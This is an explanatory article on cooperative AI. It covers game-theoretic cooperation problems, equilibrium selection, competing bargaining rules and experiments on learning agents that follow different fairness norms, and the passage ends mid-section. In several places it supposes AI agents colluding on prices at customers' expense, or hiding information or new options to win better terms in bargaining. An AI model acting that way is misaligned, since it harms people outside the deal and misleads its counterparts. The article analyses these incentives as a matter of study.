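# What cooperation between AI agents requires: fairness, compatible beliefs and transparency

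## What does it mean for AI agents to cooperate, and why can they fail?

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how AI systems can help people, firms and states reach outcomes that benefit them all. One branch studies AI agents, which are programs that choose actions on someone's behalf, such as software that negotiates a supply contract or drives a car through a busy junction. When agents from different developers meet, the people they act for usually share some interests and differ over others. For example, a buyer and a seller both gain from a sale but want different prices.

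*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a cooperation problem as a situation where agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Such situations are common. In the simplest games, with two players and two actions each, the players can rank the outcomes in 144 distinct ways, and in the vast majority of these they have at least some interest in common. The tools for analysing these situations come mostly from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

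*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes two firms that separately train agents to negotiate for them and then deploy those agents without consulting each other. We will use the same setting here and call the firms A and B. Each firm is a principal, the person, firm or state for which an AI agent acts. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party. For now, we assume that each agent pursues exactly its own firm's payoff.

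### Two kinds of conflict

Suppose the agents have agreed to exchange sales forecasts. Each can send an accurate forecast (cooperate) or a worthless one (defect). The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's agent gains by defecting whatever B's agent does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B's agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B's agent defects. B's agent faces the same choice, so both defect and each firm gets 1. In this game, called the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Mutual defection is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-optimal. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is better for one party without being worse for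 another, and both firms would be better off with 3 each than with 1 each.

In the second game, the firms need a common data format for their orders. A prefers one format and B the other, but a mismatch is worthless to both, so neither is tempted to cheat once they agree on a format. Game theorists call this game Bach or Stravinsky, after a story about two friends who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.

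| | B picks Bach | B picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria. If the two agents have settled on Bach, B's agent gets 2, and switching alone would leave it with 0. Both are Pareto-optimal as well, and the firms rank them differently. A situation with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the parties rank differently is a bargaining problem. The payoffs that the parties get if they reach no agreement form the disagreement point, which here is 0 for each. (In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1 for each, since without an agreement both defect.)

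Because this game is symmetric, it has an obvious solution. The agents can toss a fair coin that both see and use the format it selects, which gives each firm 2.5 on average. Stastny and colleagues point out that every impartial welfare function (a rule that scores outcomes for all parties together) ranks this solution highest. The coin has to be shared, though. If each agent privately picks a format at random, the two match only half the time and each firm averages 1.25, less than the 2 it would get by giving way to the other. When the payoffs aren't symmetric, different welfare functions can rank different outcomes highest.

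Agents may also bargain over how to divide a sum. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of, say, 10 units. If the responder accepts, both receive the proposed shares, and if it refuses, both receive nothing. A responder that cares only about its own payoff gains by accepting any positive offer. But if the proposer expects it to refuse anything below 4, the proposer does best to offer 4. The same reasoning applies to other thresholds, so many different splits can be equilibria.

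### Too many equilibria

Agents can sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they play it repeatedly. Suppose the agents exchange forecasts every month with no fixed end, and each firm values a payoff next month at a fraction γ of the same payoff now. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the grim trigger strategy, in which an agent cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. If both agents follow it, each firm gets 3 every month, worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. If one agent deviates by defecting, its firm gets 5 that month and 1 in every later month, worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). With these payoffs, defecting brings no gain as long as γ is at least one half.

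Grim trigger is one of many equilibria. The folk theorems characterise the long-run payoffs that players can sustain in a repeated game. Informally, if the players care enough about the future, they can sustain any average payoffs the game can produce, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. They do this by following a schedule of actions that yields those averages and punishing anyone who departs from it.

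In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so the theorem allows any feasible averages above 1. For example, both agents could cooperate in odd months, while in even months A's agent defects and B's cooperates. Firm A then averages 4 and firm B 1.5. B does worse than under constant mutual cooperation, but better than the 1 it would get by refusing. If both firms value next month at nine tenths of this one, neither gains by deviating.

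Suppose training gives A's agent this lopsided schedule and B's agent grim trigger. In month 1 both cooperate. In month 2 A's agent defects, as its schedule prescribes. In month 3 B's agent defects in response, which A's agent treats as a breach of the schedule. From month 4 on, both defect and each firm gets 1. The agents end up in mutual defection even though each followed its part of an equilibrium that is better for both firms.

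This is the equilibrium selection problem. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, likens an equilibrium to a self-enforcing contract, in which each agent wants to carry out its part if it believes the others are playing the same equilibrium. The definition of an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that agents will believe this. In Bach or Stravinsky, the problem arises in a single round when A's agent plays Bach and B's plays Stravinsky.

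Strictly speaking, then, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is also a bargaining problem, because mutual cooperation and the lopsided schedule are both Pareto-optimal and the firms prefer different ones. It is easier in practice because mutual cooperation stands out, since it treats the firms alike and yields the highest total, 6 a month against 5.5 for the lopsided schedule. Many real negotiations have no such outcome.

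Repetition has other limits. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. In repeated games, they add, standard learning algorithms often settle on mutual defection even though better equilibria exist. They also describe a model of players on a social network, where word of a defection spreads between players. As the model's parameters changed gradually, the group able to sustain cooperation shrank abruptly from everyone to no one.

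### Testing agents with strangers

The easiest way for a developer to test whether its agents cooperate is to let them play one another. Stastny and colleagues call this self-play, where agents are tested with partners from the same training run. In cross-play, the partners come from separate training runs, which is closer to what happens when two firms' agents meet. The two tests can give very different results. For example, if a training method settles on Bach in half of its runs and on Stravinsky in the other half, the agents always match in self-play, and the average payoff is 2.5. In cross-play they match half the time, and the average drops to 1.25.

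Something close to this happened when Stastny and colleagues tested LOLA, a learning algorithm in which each agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what the other learns. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents from separate runs cooperated. In a repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky with unequal payoffs, separate runs settled on different Pareto-optimal outcomes, and agents taken from different runs often failed to coordinate. Each agent had full knowledge of the other's payoffs, so not knowing what the other wanted cannot explain the failures. These games are very small, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often commercial agents would fail.

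### Where the questions come from, and the causes of failure

Two research programmes took up these problems at about the same time. In 2019 and 2020 Jesse Clifton set out the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on how to avoid conflict between AI systems powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The Center works on reducing the risk of suffering on a vast scale, and its agenda draws on the study of war and international relations as much as on machine learning. Dafoe and colleagues followed in December 2020 with a broader programme, with examples ranging from lane changes on a motorway to preparing for pandemics. Among other things, they criticised machine learning for concentrating on chess, Go, poker and other contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In their citation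 analysis, such contests made up around 10–15% of machine-learning papers' references to multi-agent work, compared with 2% in economics.

Dafoe and colleagues trace failures of cooperation to gaps in understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, which they illustrate with small games. In one, two researchers want to work together. One is happy with either of two topics, but the other wants one in particular. If the flexible researcher doesn't know which topic the other wants, it may choose the wrong one, and better understanding would be enough to prevent that. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone does worse than one who settles for a hare. Each hunter may know all the payoffs but not what the other will do, and a simple announcement helps with this.

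Announcements don't work in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each has a reason to say it will drive on, and to pretend not to hear when the other says the same. A commitment, which is a binding decision to act in a stated way whatever the consequences, can settle the matter. If one driver visibly commits to going straight, the other does best to swerve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one side can secure cooperation by committing to cooperate if and only if the other does. Institutions, which for Dafoe and colleagues include informal norms as well as courts and governments, can make such commitments possible by linking one encounter to the next or by changing the payoffs.

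Commitments can also cause the crash, if both drivers make them. This is one of five causes of conflict between intelligent agents that the Center on Long-Term Risk lists in an overview of its research. A patent dispute between firms A and B shows how they work. Say the patent is worth 10, A has a 60% chance of winning in court, and a lawsuit costs each side 2. Going to court is then worth 4 to A and 2 to B on average, and a settlement that gives A 6 and B 4 is better for both. The agents may still miss it for any of these reasons:

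- Each side has private information about its strength or resolve. If each firm puts its own chance of winning at 80%, each expects 6 from the court, and no division of 10 gives both of them 6. Each also has a reason to overstate its case, so talking may not close the gap. Agents that start from a common prior, the same probabilities over each other's private information, are less exposed to this.
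- One side cannot credibly commit to the settlement. If B expects A to stop paying the agreed fee once A's position improves, B may prefer to sue now.
- The agents observe each other imperfectly. A payment that the bank has delayed looks like a broken promise, and the punishment for it starts a real conflict.
- The agents have made incompatible commitments, for example if each is bound to accept no less than 7.
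- An agent lacks the motivation to look for an agreement, or places value on harming the other side.

Of these causes, only the missing motivation points to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make an agent pursue what its principal wants. The Center argues that the other causes can all produce conflict between agents that serve their principals faithfully. Dafoe and colleagues similarly distinguish the "vertical" problem of aligning an agent with its principal from the "horizontal" problem of coordinating several principals.

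Conitzer and Oesterheld give a sharper example. Two agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7, and the lower level determines the quality of the service. Each agent's payoff is that quality, plus a bonus of 4 if its own level is the lower one, or 2 if the levels are equal. At 7 and 7, each agent gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. At 6 and 6, an agent gains by dropping to 5, and so on down to 0 and 0. This is the only equilibrium, and there the service is worthless and each agent gets 2. It is fair to doubt that these agents are "almost perfectly aligned", since a bonus of 4 is large relative to a top quality of 7. But with quality levels from 0 to 700 and the same bonus, each agent would care almost entirely about quality, and the only equilibrium would still be 0 and 0.

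One objection to researching such traps now is that sufficiently capable agents may find their own way out of them. The Center concedes that the ability to cooperate is useful to almost any agent and that intelligent systems will often find ways to do it. It replies that observation may leave an agent with several plausible models of its counterpart, especially when the counterpart has reasons to conceal its private information, and that early AI systems will already have to bargain over how to build their successors. It also acknowledges that other researchers disagree, and does not attempt a full defence. Bach or Stravinsky lends the reply some support, because even two brilliant agents cannot deduce which format the other will pick if they cannot communicate and share no convention. If they can talk first, the objection is much stronger, and the dispute depends on whether talking will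 settle matters when each side gains by holding out.

The definitions above count only the parties to the game, but their cooperation can harm others. If firms A and B are rival sellers and "cooperate" means "keep the price high", their customers pay for the increase from 1 each to 3 each. This is collusion, cooperation at the expense of people outside the agreement, and Conitzer and Oesterheld name pricing as a case where people generally want AI agents to compete. Dafoe and colleagues add that reputation systems on the dark web help criminals to cooperate. They nevertheless propose, as a working hypothesis, that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm. They argue that these gains directly benefit those who cooperate, while gains in the skill of coercion tend to cancel out when all sides make them. This argument depends heavily on cooperative skill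 being widely shared. If sellers' agents learn to cooperate with one another before buyers' agents do, it gives little reason to think the buyers will be protected.

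## What counts as a fair outcome?

A shared coin toss settles the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky. Stastny and colleagues also give a version in which the firms have different amounts at stake. If both agents pick firm A's preferred format, A gets 4 and B gets 1. If they pick B's, each gets 2.

| | B picks Bach | B picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

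The disagreement point is still 0 for each firm. The agents can again use a shared lottery. If they pick Bach with probability p, A averages 2 + 2p and B averages 2 − p. Raising p gives A twice as much as B loses, and the firms have to decide which value of p is fair.

### Four rules

The utilitarian rule picks the agreement with the highest total payoff. The economist John Harsanyi defended it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Bach has a total of 5 and Stravinsky a total of 4, so the rule picks Bach.

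Under the egalitarian rule, which Ehud Kalai derived from axioms in 1977, the fair outcome is the one that makes the smaller of the parties' gains over the disagreement point as large as possible. B's gain is the smaller one under any lottery, and it is largest when the agents always pick Stravinsky.

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) derived a different rule, which maximises the product of the two gains. Either format gives a product of 4, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, more than any other lottery.

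Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed an alternative to Nash's rule that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Here A can hope for at most 4 and B for at most 2, and a fair coin flip gives each three quarters of its maximum.

In the formulas below, V is a party's payoff from an agreement and d is its payoff at the disagreement point. M is the most it could get from any agreement that leaves the other party no worse off than disagreement would.

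| Rule | Which agreement it picks | Payoffs to A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | highest V_A + V_B | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | highest min(V_A − d_A, V_B − d_B) | 2, 2 |
| Nash | highest (V_A − d_A) × (V_B − d_B) | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | highest payoffs for which (V_A − d_A)/(M_A − d_A) = (V_B − d_B)/(M_B − d_B) | 3, 1.5 |

### Comparing one party's payoffs with another's

If we multiply all of B's payoffs by ten and leave A's unchanged, Bach is worth 4 to A and 10 to B, and Stravinsky is worth 2 to A and 20 to B. The totals are 14 and 22, so the utilitarian rule switches to Stravinsky. The egalitarian rule switches to Bach, because A now has the smaller gain and Bach gives it 4 instead of 2. The other two rules still select the fair coin. Every product in Nash's rule grows tenfold, so their order doesn't change, and the coin still gives each party three quarters of its best possible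 gain.

Whether this is a flaw in the utilitarian and egalitarian rules depends on what the payoffs measure. Nash used expected utility theory, which represents a person's preferences, including preferences over gambles, with numbers. In this theory, u and au + b represent the same preferences for any positive a. Firm B would accept the same gambles whether its payoffs were written as 10 and 20 or as 1 and 2. To apply either rule, we therefore need to know how much a unit of B's payoff counts against a unit of A's, which we can't learn from B's preferences. Economists call this an interpersonal comparison of utility.

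This matters in practice for AI agents because a developer can multiply an agent's reward by ten without changing which outcomes the agent prefers. If B's developer expects a utilitarian rule, it can move the choice from Bach to Stravinsky by tripling B's payoffs. If A's developer expects an egalitarian rule, it can get Bach by dividing A's payoffs by four, which makes A look like the party with less.

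As Rachmilevitch (2023) describes, Nash's outcome satisfies both the utilitarian and the egalitarian rule for some choice of units, and in any given units it lies between the outcomes those two rules pick. In our game, doubling B's payoffs gives the units in which all three rules agree. Bach is then worth (4, 2) and Stravinsky (2, 4). Both total 6, so a utilitarian has no objection to a coin toss, and an egalitarian prefers it because it gives each firm 3 on average. The doubling also makes the game symmetric, so anyone who thinks the units are arbitrary should treat the original game as symmetric too.

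Ng argues in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that questions about equality and distribution require comparing different people's utility, and that common sense supports doing so. He draws on Francis Edgeworth's proposal to measure happiness in units of the smallest increase a person can notice. This might work for people, but it is hard to see how it would apply to two firms.

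Firms can often use money instead. As Nash observes, if the parties can pay each other and value money roughly in proportion to its amount, his solution gives both the same money profit. Suppose the payoffs in the original game are in thousands of euros. The firms can then pick Bach, which earns 5 in total, and A can pay B 1.5, leaving each with 2.5. The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules all pick this outcome, and the utilitarian rule allows it because the payment doesn't change the total. This settles the dispute if both firms accept profit as the measure.

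Some tests of fairness need no comparison between parties. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) describes two for dividing goods. A division is proportional if each of n people gets at least 1/n of the total value, by that person's own valuation. It is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. We can apply both tests to an example in Nash's paper, where Bill and Jack barter nine objects without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his own scale and Jack gains 5 on his, but the scales are arbitrary, so this doesn't show that Bill did better. After the trade, Bill values his own goods at 24 and Jack's at 10, while Jack values his own at 11 and Bill's at 5. The division is therefore envy-free, and it is also proportional because each man has more than half of the total value by his own valuation.

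### What the axioms require

The usual way to choose between bargaining rules is to ask which general properties, or axioms, a rule should have. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, surveys the results. In words, the main axioms are:

- **Individual rationality:** no party ends up worse off than at the disagreement point.
- **Pareto optimality:** the rule always picks a Pareto-optimal agreement.
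- **Symmetry:** if swapping the two parties leaves the bargaining problem unchanged, both get the same payoff.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the units or the zero point of one party's payoffs doesn't change which agreement the rule picks.
- **Contraction independence:** if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the rule still picks it. Nash's followers often call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
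- **Individual monotonicity:** if new agreements become possible and the most that the other party could hope for stays the same, a party doesn't lose.
- **Strong monotonicity:** no party ever loses when new agreements become possible.

| | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual rationality | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Pareto optimality | yes | weak form only | yes | yes |
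| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale invariance | no | no | yes | yes |
| Contraction independence | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Individual monotonicity | no | yes | no | yes |
| Strong monotonicity | no | yes | no | no |

Under the utilitarian rule, several outcomes can tie for the highest total payoff, as in the game with B's payoffs doubled. The rule meets the symmetry axiom only if it breaks such ties evenly.

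The egalitarian rule's "weak form" means that no other agreement is better for both parties, though one may be better for a single party. With B's payoffs multiplied by ten, A can get at most 4. Kalai's original rule equalizes gains exactly, so it picks 4 each, even though B could get 10 without A getting less. Stastny and colleagues require the outcome to be Pareto-optimal, which is why the egalitarian choice above was (4, 10). With this requirement, the rule no longer satisfies strong monotonicity. If (4, 10) is the only agreement at first and (6, 6) then becomes possible, the amended rule moves to (6, 6) and B loses 4.

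Nash proved that only his rule satisfies all four of Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and contraction independence. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity and proved that only their rule satisfies the new set. Kalai later replaced scale invariance with the weaker condition that the outcome not depend on where each party's zero point is set, and required only the weak form of Pareto optimality. He showed that only the egalitarian rule satisfies these two conditions along with symmetry and strong monotonicity. Two developers can therefore each give their agents a well-founded rule and still end up with agents that aim for different outcomes.

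The asymmetric game shows how these proofs work. Scale invariance lets us double B's payoffs, which makes the game symmetric. Symmetry and Pareto optimality then require 3 each, and halving B's payoff gives (3, 1.5) in the original units. This argument uses only the axioms that Nash's rule shares with Kalai and Smorodinsky's, so the two rules agree here.

Most bargaining problems can't be made symmetric by changing units, and for these Nash needed contraction independence. He chose units in which the outcome with the highest product is (1, 1). Every available outcome then has a total of at most 2, since a lottery between (1, 1) and an outcome with a higher total could reach a higher product. He enclosed all the available outcomes in a larger, symmetric set in which no total exceeds 2. In that set, (1, 1) is the only choice that satisfies symmetry and Pareto optimality. By contraction independence,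 (1, 1) must also be the choice from the original, smaller set.

### The case for each rule, and the counterexamples

Nash defends contraction independence by arguing that if the parties consider an agreement fair when many others are possible, they should be willing to promise each other not to pursue some of the alternatives. Their situation is then the same as if those alternatives had never existed.

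The best-known objection to Nash's rule is that a party can end up worse off when the available options improve. Suppose firms A and B can choose between joint projects worth (20, 0), (0, 20) and (15, 15), or a lottery between them. All four rules pick (15, 15). The firms then discover a project worth (20, 14). The product of its payoffs is 280, compared with 225 for the old choice, so Nash's rule switches to it and B's payoff falls from 15 to 14. Yet B's highest possible payoff is still 20, and for any given payoff to A, B could now get at least as much as before. An agent in B's position that expects Nash's rule would have a reason to hide the new project. The utilitarian rule also switches, because the new project raises the total payoff from 30 to 34. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead picks a lottery between the new project and (0, 20) that gives both firms about 15.4.

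The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can also give an awkward result, because it depends on the most each party could hope to get, even when neither will get that much. Suppose the firms share 10 hours of computing time, and each hour is worth 1 to either of them. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both give them 5 hours each. Now suppose A's software can use only 5 hours. An equal split is still possible, and Nash's rule keeps it. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A 3.3 hours and B 6.7, because the most A could hope for has halved. A loses 1.7 hours because it can no longer use hours that it was never going to get. A defender of the rule could reply that A's claim to the time is now weaker.

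Reversing the same example shows why the rule fails strong monotonicity. If A upgrades its software and can then use all 10 hours, B's share drops from 6.7 hours to 5. Stastny and colleagues list the rule as satisfying a condition they call resource monotonicity, under which no agent should lose when the payoff from any outcome rises. In this example, A's payoff from some outcomes rises, yet B loses, so the table above follows Kıbrıs instead.

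Models of the bargaining process also support Nash's rule. In one that Kıbrıs describes, two parties take turns proposing a division until one accepts. As they become more patient, the equilibrium approaches the outcome under Nash's rule. In another, by Eric van Damme, each party names a bargaining rule. If the rules give different outcomes, the parties discard every agreement that gives either of them more than its own rule would, and apply the rules again to the remaining agreements. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name Nash's.

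The computing example shows why. Suppose A's software can use only 5 hours, A names Nash's rule and B names Kalai–Smorodinsky. A asks for 5 hours and B for 6.7. Once they discard the agreements that give B more than 6.7, B's rule gives B only 5.7. Repeating this step lowers B's share to 5.3, and then further towards 5. Nash's rule still gives A 5 hours each time, because it satisfies contraction independence. This is a strong argument for choosing Nash's rule if a developer expects to meet agents with other rules, but it depends on everyone accepting van Damme's procedure.

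Such models mainly support Nash's rule as a description of what rational bargainers will do. Kıbrıs distinguishes this from using a rule as a prescription, as an arbitrator might, and a rule that describes bargaining well may not prescribe a fair outcome. In his main example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the tariff rate t, from 0 to 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. The candidate's payoff is t, the Union's is 1 − t, and both get 0 if the talks fail. Nash's rule sets the tariff at one half. If the candidate is more averse to risk, with a payoff of √t, Nash's rule lowers the tariff to one third, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lowers it to 0.38. A party that dreads failure will plausibly settle for less, but it is much harder to argue that it deserves less. It also has a reason to hide its fear, because when Kıbrıs lets the two sides report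 their own payoffs under Nash's rule, each does best to act as if it were indifferent to risk, whatever the other reports. Scale invariance removes the incentive to exaggerate units, but not the incentive to hide risk aversion.

The egalitarian rule's main attraction is strong monotonicity. Since no party can lose from a new opportunity, none has a reason to hide or block one. Saglam traces the rule to John Rawls, who argued in 1971 that a just society should favour its worst-off members. The standard objection is that the rule will accept almost any loss to one party for a tiny gain to the other. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two equilibria, with payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), and call the second unreasonable because no impartial welfare function would prefer it to the first. With a shared lottery, though, the egalitarian rule picks (1, 11) a third of the time, because both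 firms then average 10.33. Compared with always playing (15, 10), B gains 0.33 and A loses 4.67.

Harsanyi gave two arguments for the utilitarian rule. In the first, an impartial observer ranks the outcomes as if the observer had an equal chance of being either party. In the asymmetric game, Bach is then worth (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 to the observer and Stravinsky 2. In general, the observer prefers the outcome with the highest total payoff. The second argument is a theorem that if a group's preferences meet the consistency conditions expected utility theory sets for one person, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' payoffs.

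Nash's rule does not meet those conditions. It scores Bach and Stravinsky at 4 each, but a coin toss between them at 4.5. Nash himself assumes that, for a single person, a gamble between two equally good prizes is as good as either prize. Critics of Harsanyi can answer that groups differ from individuals here. When two people want the same indivisible thing, tossing a coin may be fairer than giving it to one of them, and a theory based only on the final payoffs leaves this out.

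A more common complaint is that the utilitarian rule maximizes the total without regard to how it is divided. In another version of the tariff example, the Union's payoff is 2(1 − t), so it gains twice as much from a lower tariff as the candidate loses. The total, 2 − t, is highest at a tariff of zero, which leaves the candidate with nothing. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule keep the tariff at one half, and the egalitarian rule raises it to two thirds. The utilitarian rule may even leave a party worse off than if it had walked away. It ranks an agreement worth 12 to A and −1 to B above one worth 5 to each, although B would refuse the first. Restricting the rule to agreements that both sides would accept prevents this, but B still gains nothing, because the rule then selects a lottery between the two agreements that gives A about 10.8 and B exactly 0.

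### Who sets the disagreement point?

The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules all measure gains from the disagreement point, so a party can improve its outcome by changing what happens if the talks fail. Nash's 1950 paper avoids the problem by assuming that neither party can affect the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) drops this assumption and allows threats. Each party first commits to what it will do if there is no agreement. The payoffs from carrying out both threats become the disagreement point, and the parties bargain from there.

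In the patent dispute from the previous section, the firms divide 10, and going to court is worth 4 to A and 2 to B. All three rules share the remaining 4 equally, which gives the settlement of 6 and 4. Suppose A threatens a longer lawsuit, which would cost A 3 and B 4 instead of 2 each. Court would then be worth 3 to A and 0 to B, and the same rules would give A 6.5 and B 3.5, so A would gain 0.5 without the lawsuit taking place. When the parties are dividing a fixed sum, a threat benefits the side making it if carrying it out would hurt the other side more.

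B might not believe the threat, because A would lose an extra unit by carrying it out. Nash assumed that the parties could enforce their agreements, and his theory applies only if they are also bound by their threats. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) extends the theory to parties that meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, and finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem for them. A developer could also make a threat credible by fixing an agent's behaviour in advance.

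One reason for a fair rule to respond to threats is that a party won't accept less than it can get without an agreement. If a rule gave A only 3.5 when A could get 4 in court, A would sue. But a rule that rewards threats gives both sides an incentive to invest in ways of harming each other. The utilitarian rule in its original form avoids this because it ignores the disagreement point, but for the same reason it can select agreements that one side would refuse.

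One possible compromise lets a party benefit from improving its own alternatives, for example by finding another buyer, but not from making the other side's worse. Part of this idea is already in the theory as disagreement point monotonicity, the axiom that a party shouldn't lose when its own fallback improves. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* (2011) shows that this axiom can replace individual monotonicity in deriving the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, if we add a restricted form of contraction independence. The other part is harder to state, because it requires a view about what each party is entitled to before the bargaining starts. In the patent dispute, B might argue that A should pay for every use of the invention until a court decides, while A argues that it should be free to use it until then. These positions imply different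 disagreement points, and none of the four rules determines which one to use.

### What the payoffs leave out

All four rules use only the payoffs of the possible agreements and of disagreement. Kıbrıs notes that two negotiations with the same payoffs must therefore have the same solution, however else they differ, and that critics have objected to this. If a party gets little from an agreement, such a rule gives the same result whether the reason is need, expensive tastes or a mistake about what the goods are worth.

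Researchers have asked people whether such reasons matter. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* describes a survey with questions such as how to divide 12 grapefruit between Jones and Smith as justly as possible. In some versions Smith needs more grapefruit than Jones, in others he believes they are less nutritious, and in others the two men's tastes differ. Yaari and Bar-Hillel, in *On dividing justly* (1984), used judgements about justice to evaluate utilitarianism, the principle of doing the best for the worst-off, and several bargaining rules. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* points out that defining a fairness property doesn't show that people want it or use it to make decisions. Surveys can help a developer learn what its users consider fair, but if two firms' users disagree, the results won't show which of them is right.

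Contribution raises a similar difficulty. Suppose A did two thirds of the work on a project that earns 10. If both firms value money equally and get nothing without an agreement, every rule that satisfies symmetry treats an even split as fair. Dropping symmetry from Nash's axioms gives a family of weighted rules, which raise each party's gain to a power (its weight) before multiplying. With weights of two thirds and one third, A gets 6.7 and B gets 3.3. But the axioms don't determine the weights, and Kıbrıs interprets the weights as bargaining power, which may have little to do with who did the work.

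The four rules also leave out people outside the agreement. When rival sellers collude, the rules specify how to share the extra profit, but the customers don't appear in any of the formulas. The utilitarian rule is the easiest to extend, since we can add the customers' payoffs to the total. If the sellers' gain is just money taken from the customers, the total doesn't rise. The other three rules use each party's gain over disagreement and assume that every party can refuse an agreement, so to include the customers we would have to decide whether they get a veto. With a veto, they could block any agreement that raises their prices, but they could also block a merger that lowers costs for everyone else, or demand a share of the savings in return for their consent.

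## What happens when agents hold different ideas of fairness?

In the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, Bach gives firm A 4 and firm B 1, and Stravinsky gives each firm 2. Suppose A's developer trains its agent on the utilitarian rule and B's developer uses the egalitarian rule. A's agent picks Bach, B's agent picks Stravinsky, and both firms get 0. Both would have got something if the agents had shared either rule. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, where agents follow different but defensible welfare functions that pick different outcomes. They tested how learning agents handle it and whether changing the agents' design helps.

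### Four games and two learning algorithms

The four games in the experiment differ in whether an agent can gain by cheating and whether reasonable welfare functions pick different outcomes.

| Game | Can an agent gain by cheating? | Do welfare functions disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | yes | no |
| Coin Game | yes | no |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | no | yes |
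| Asymmetric Coin Game | yes | yes |

In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid and pick up red and blue coins. A player gets 1 for every coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Their combined score is highest if each picks up only its own colour, but each can raise its own score by taking coins of both colours.

In the asymmetric version, two coins appear at a time. The players must step on the "cooperation coin" together to collect it, while only the player of the matching colour can collect the "disagreement coin". The total payoff is highest if they always go for the cooperation coin, but this benefits one player more than the other. A welfare function that also rewards equality is therefore highest when the less favoured player sometimes takes a disagreement coin.

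The first learning algorithm was LOLA, whose agents anticipate each other's learning. Developers don't give LOLA a welfare function, so any that its agents appear to follow is a by-product of training.

The other algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, does start from a welfare function. It trains a cooperative policy that maximises this function and a punishment policy. Once deployed, the agent compares the rewards from the other player's actual move with those from the move the cooperative policy prescribes. If it concludes that the other player has defected, it punishes for a while and then returns to cooperation. Stastny and colleagues trained some of these agents on the utilitarian rule and others on an "inequity-averse" one, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards from the total payoff.

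They then compared self-play with cross-play. Their score counted an outcome as fully successful if it was the best under any welfare function in the experiment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, cross-play scores were slightly lower than self-play scores when both agents had the same welfare function, and much lower when they had different ones.

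Stastny and colleagues sorted the LOLA agents by welfare function only after training, according to the outcomes they reached, which limits what we can conclude from them. In the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all of them ended up close to the egalitarian outcome, and the ones labelled "utilitarian" were only slightly different, so mixing the two groups caused little extra failure. The clearest evidence therefore comes from approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Even there, the researchers discarded some runs of Bach or Stravinsky, in which agents trained on the utilitarian rule had learned the egalitarian outcome. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of a clash between rules, but it means we can't tell from the scores how often such clashes would arise.

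### Mistaking a different norm for cheating

In Bach or Stravinsky, an agent gains nothing by picking the "wrong" format, so approximate Markov tit-for-tat doesn't count this as defection. It has no other way to respond to a mismatch, so the agents keep choosing different formats.

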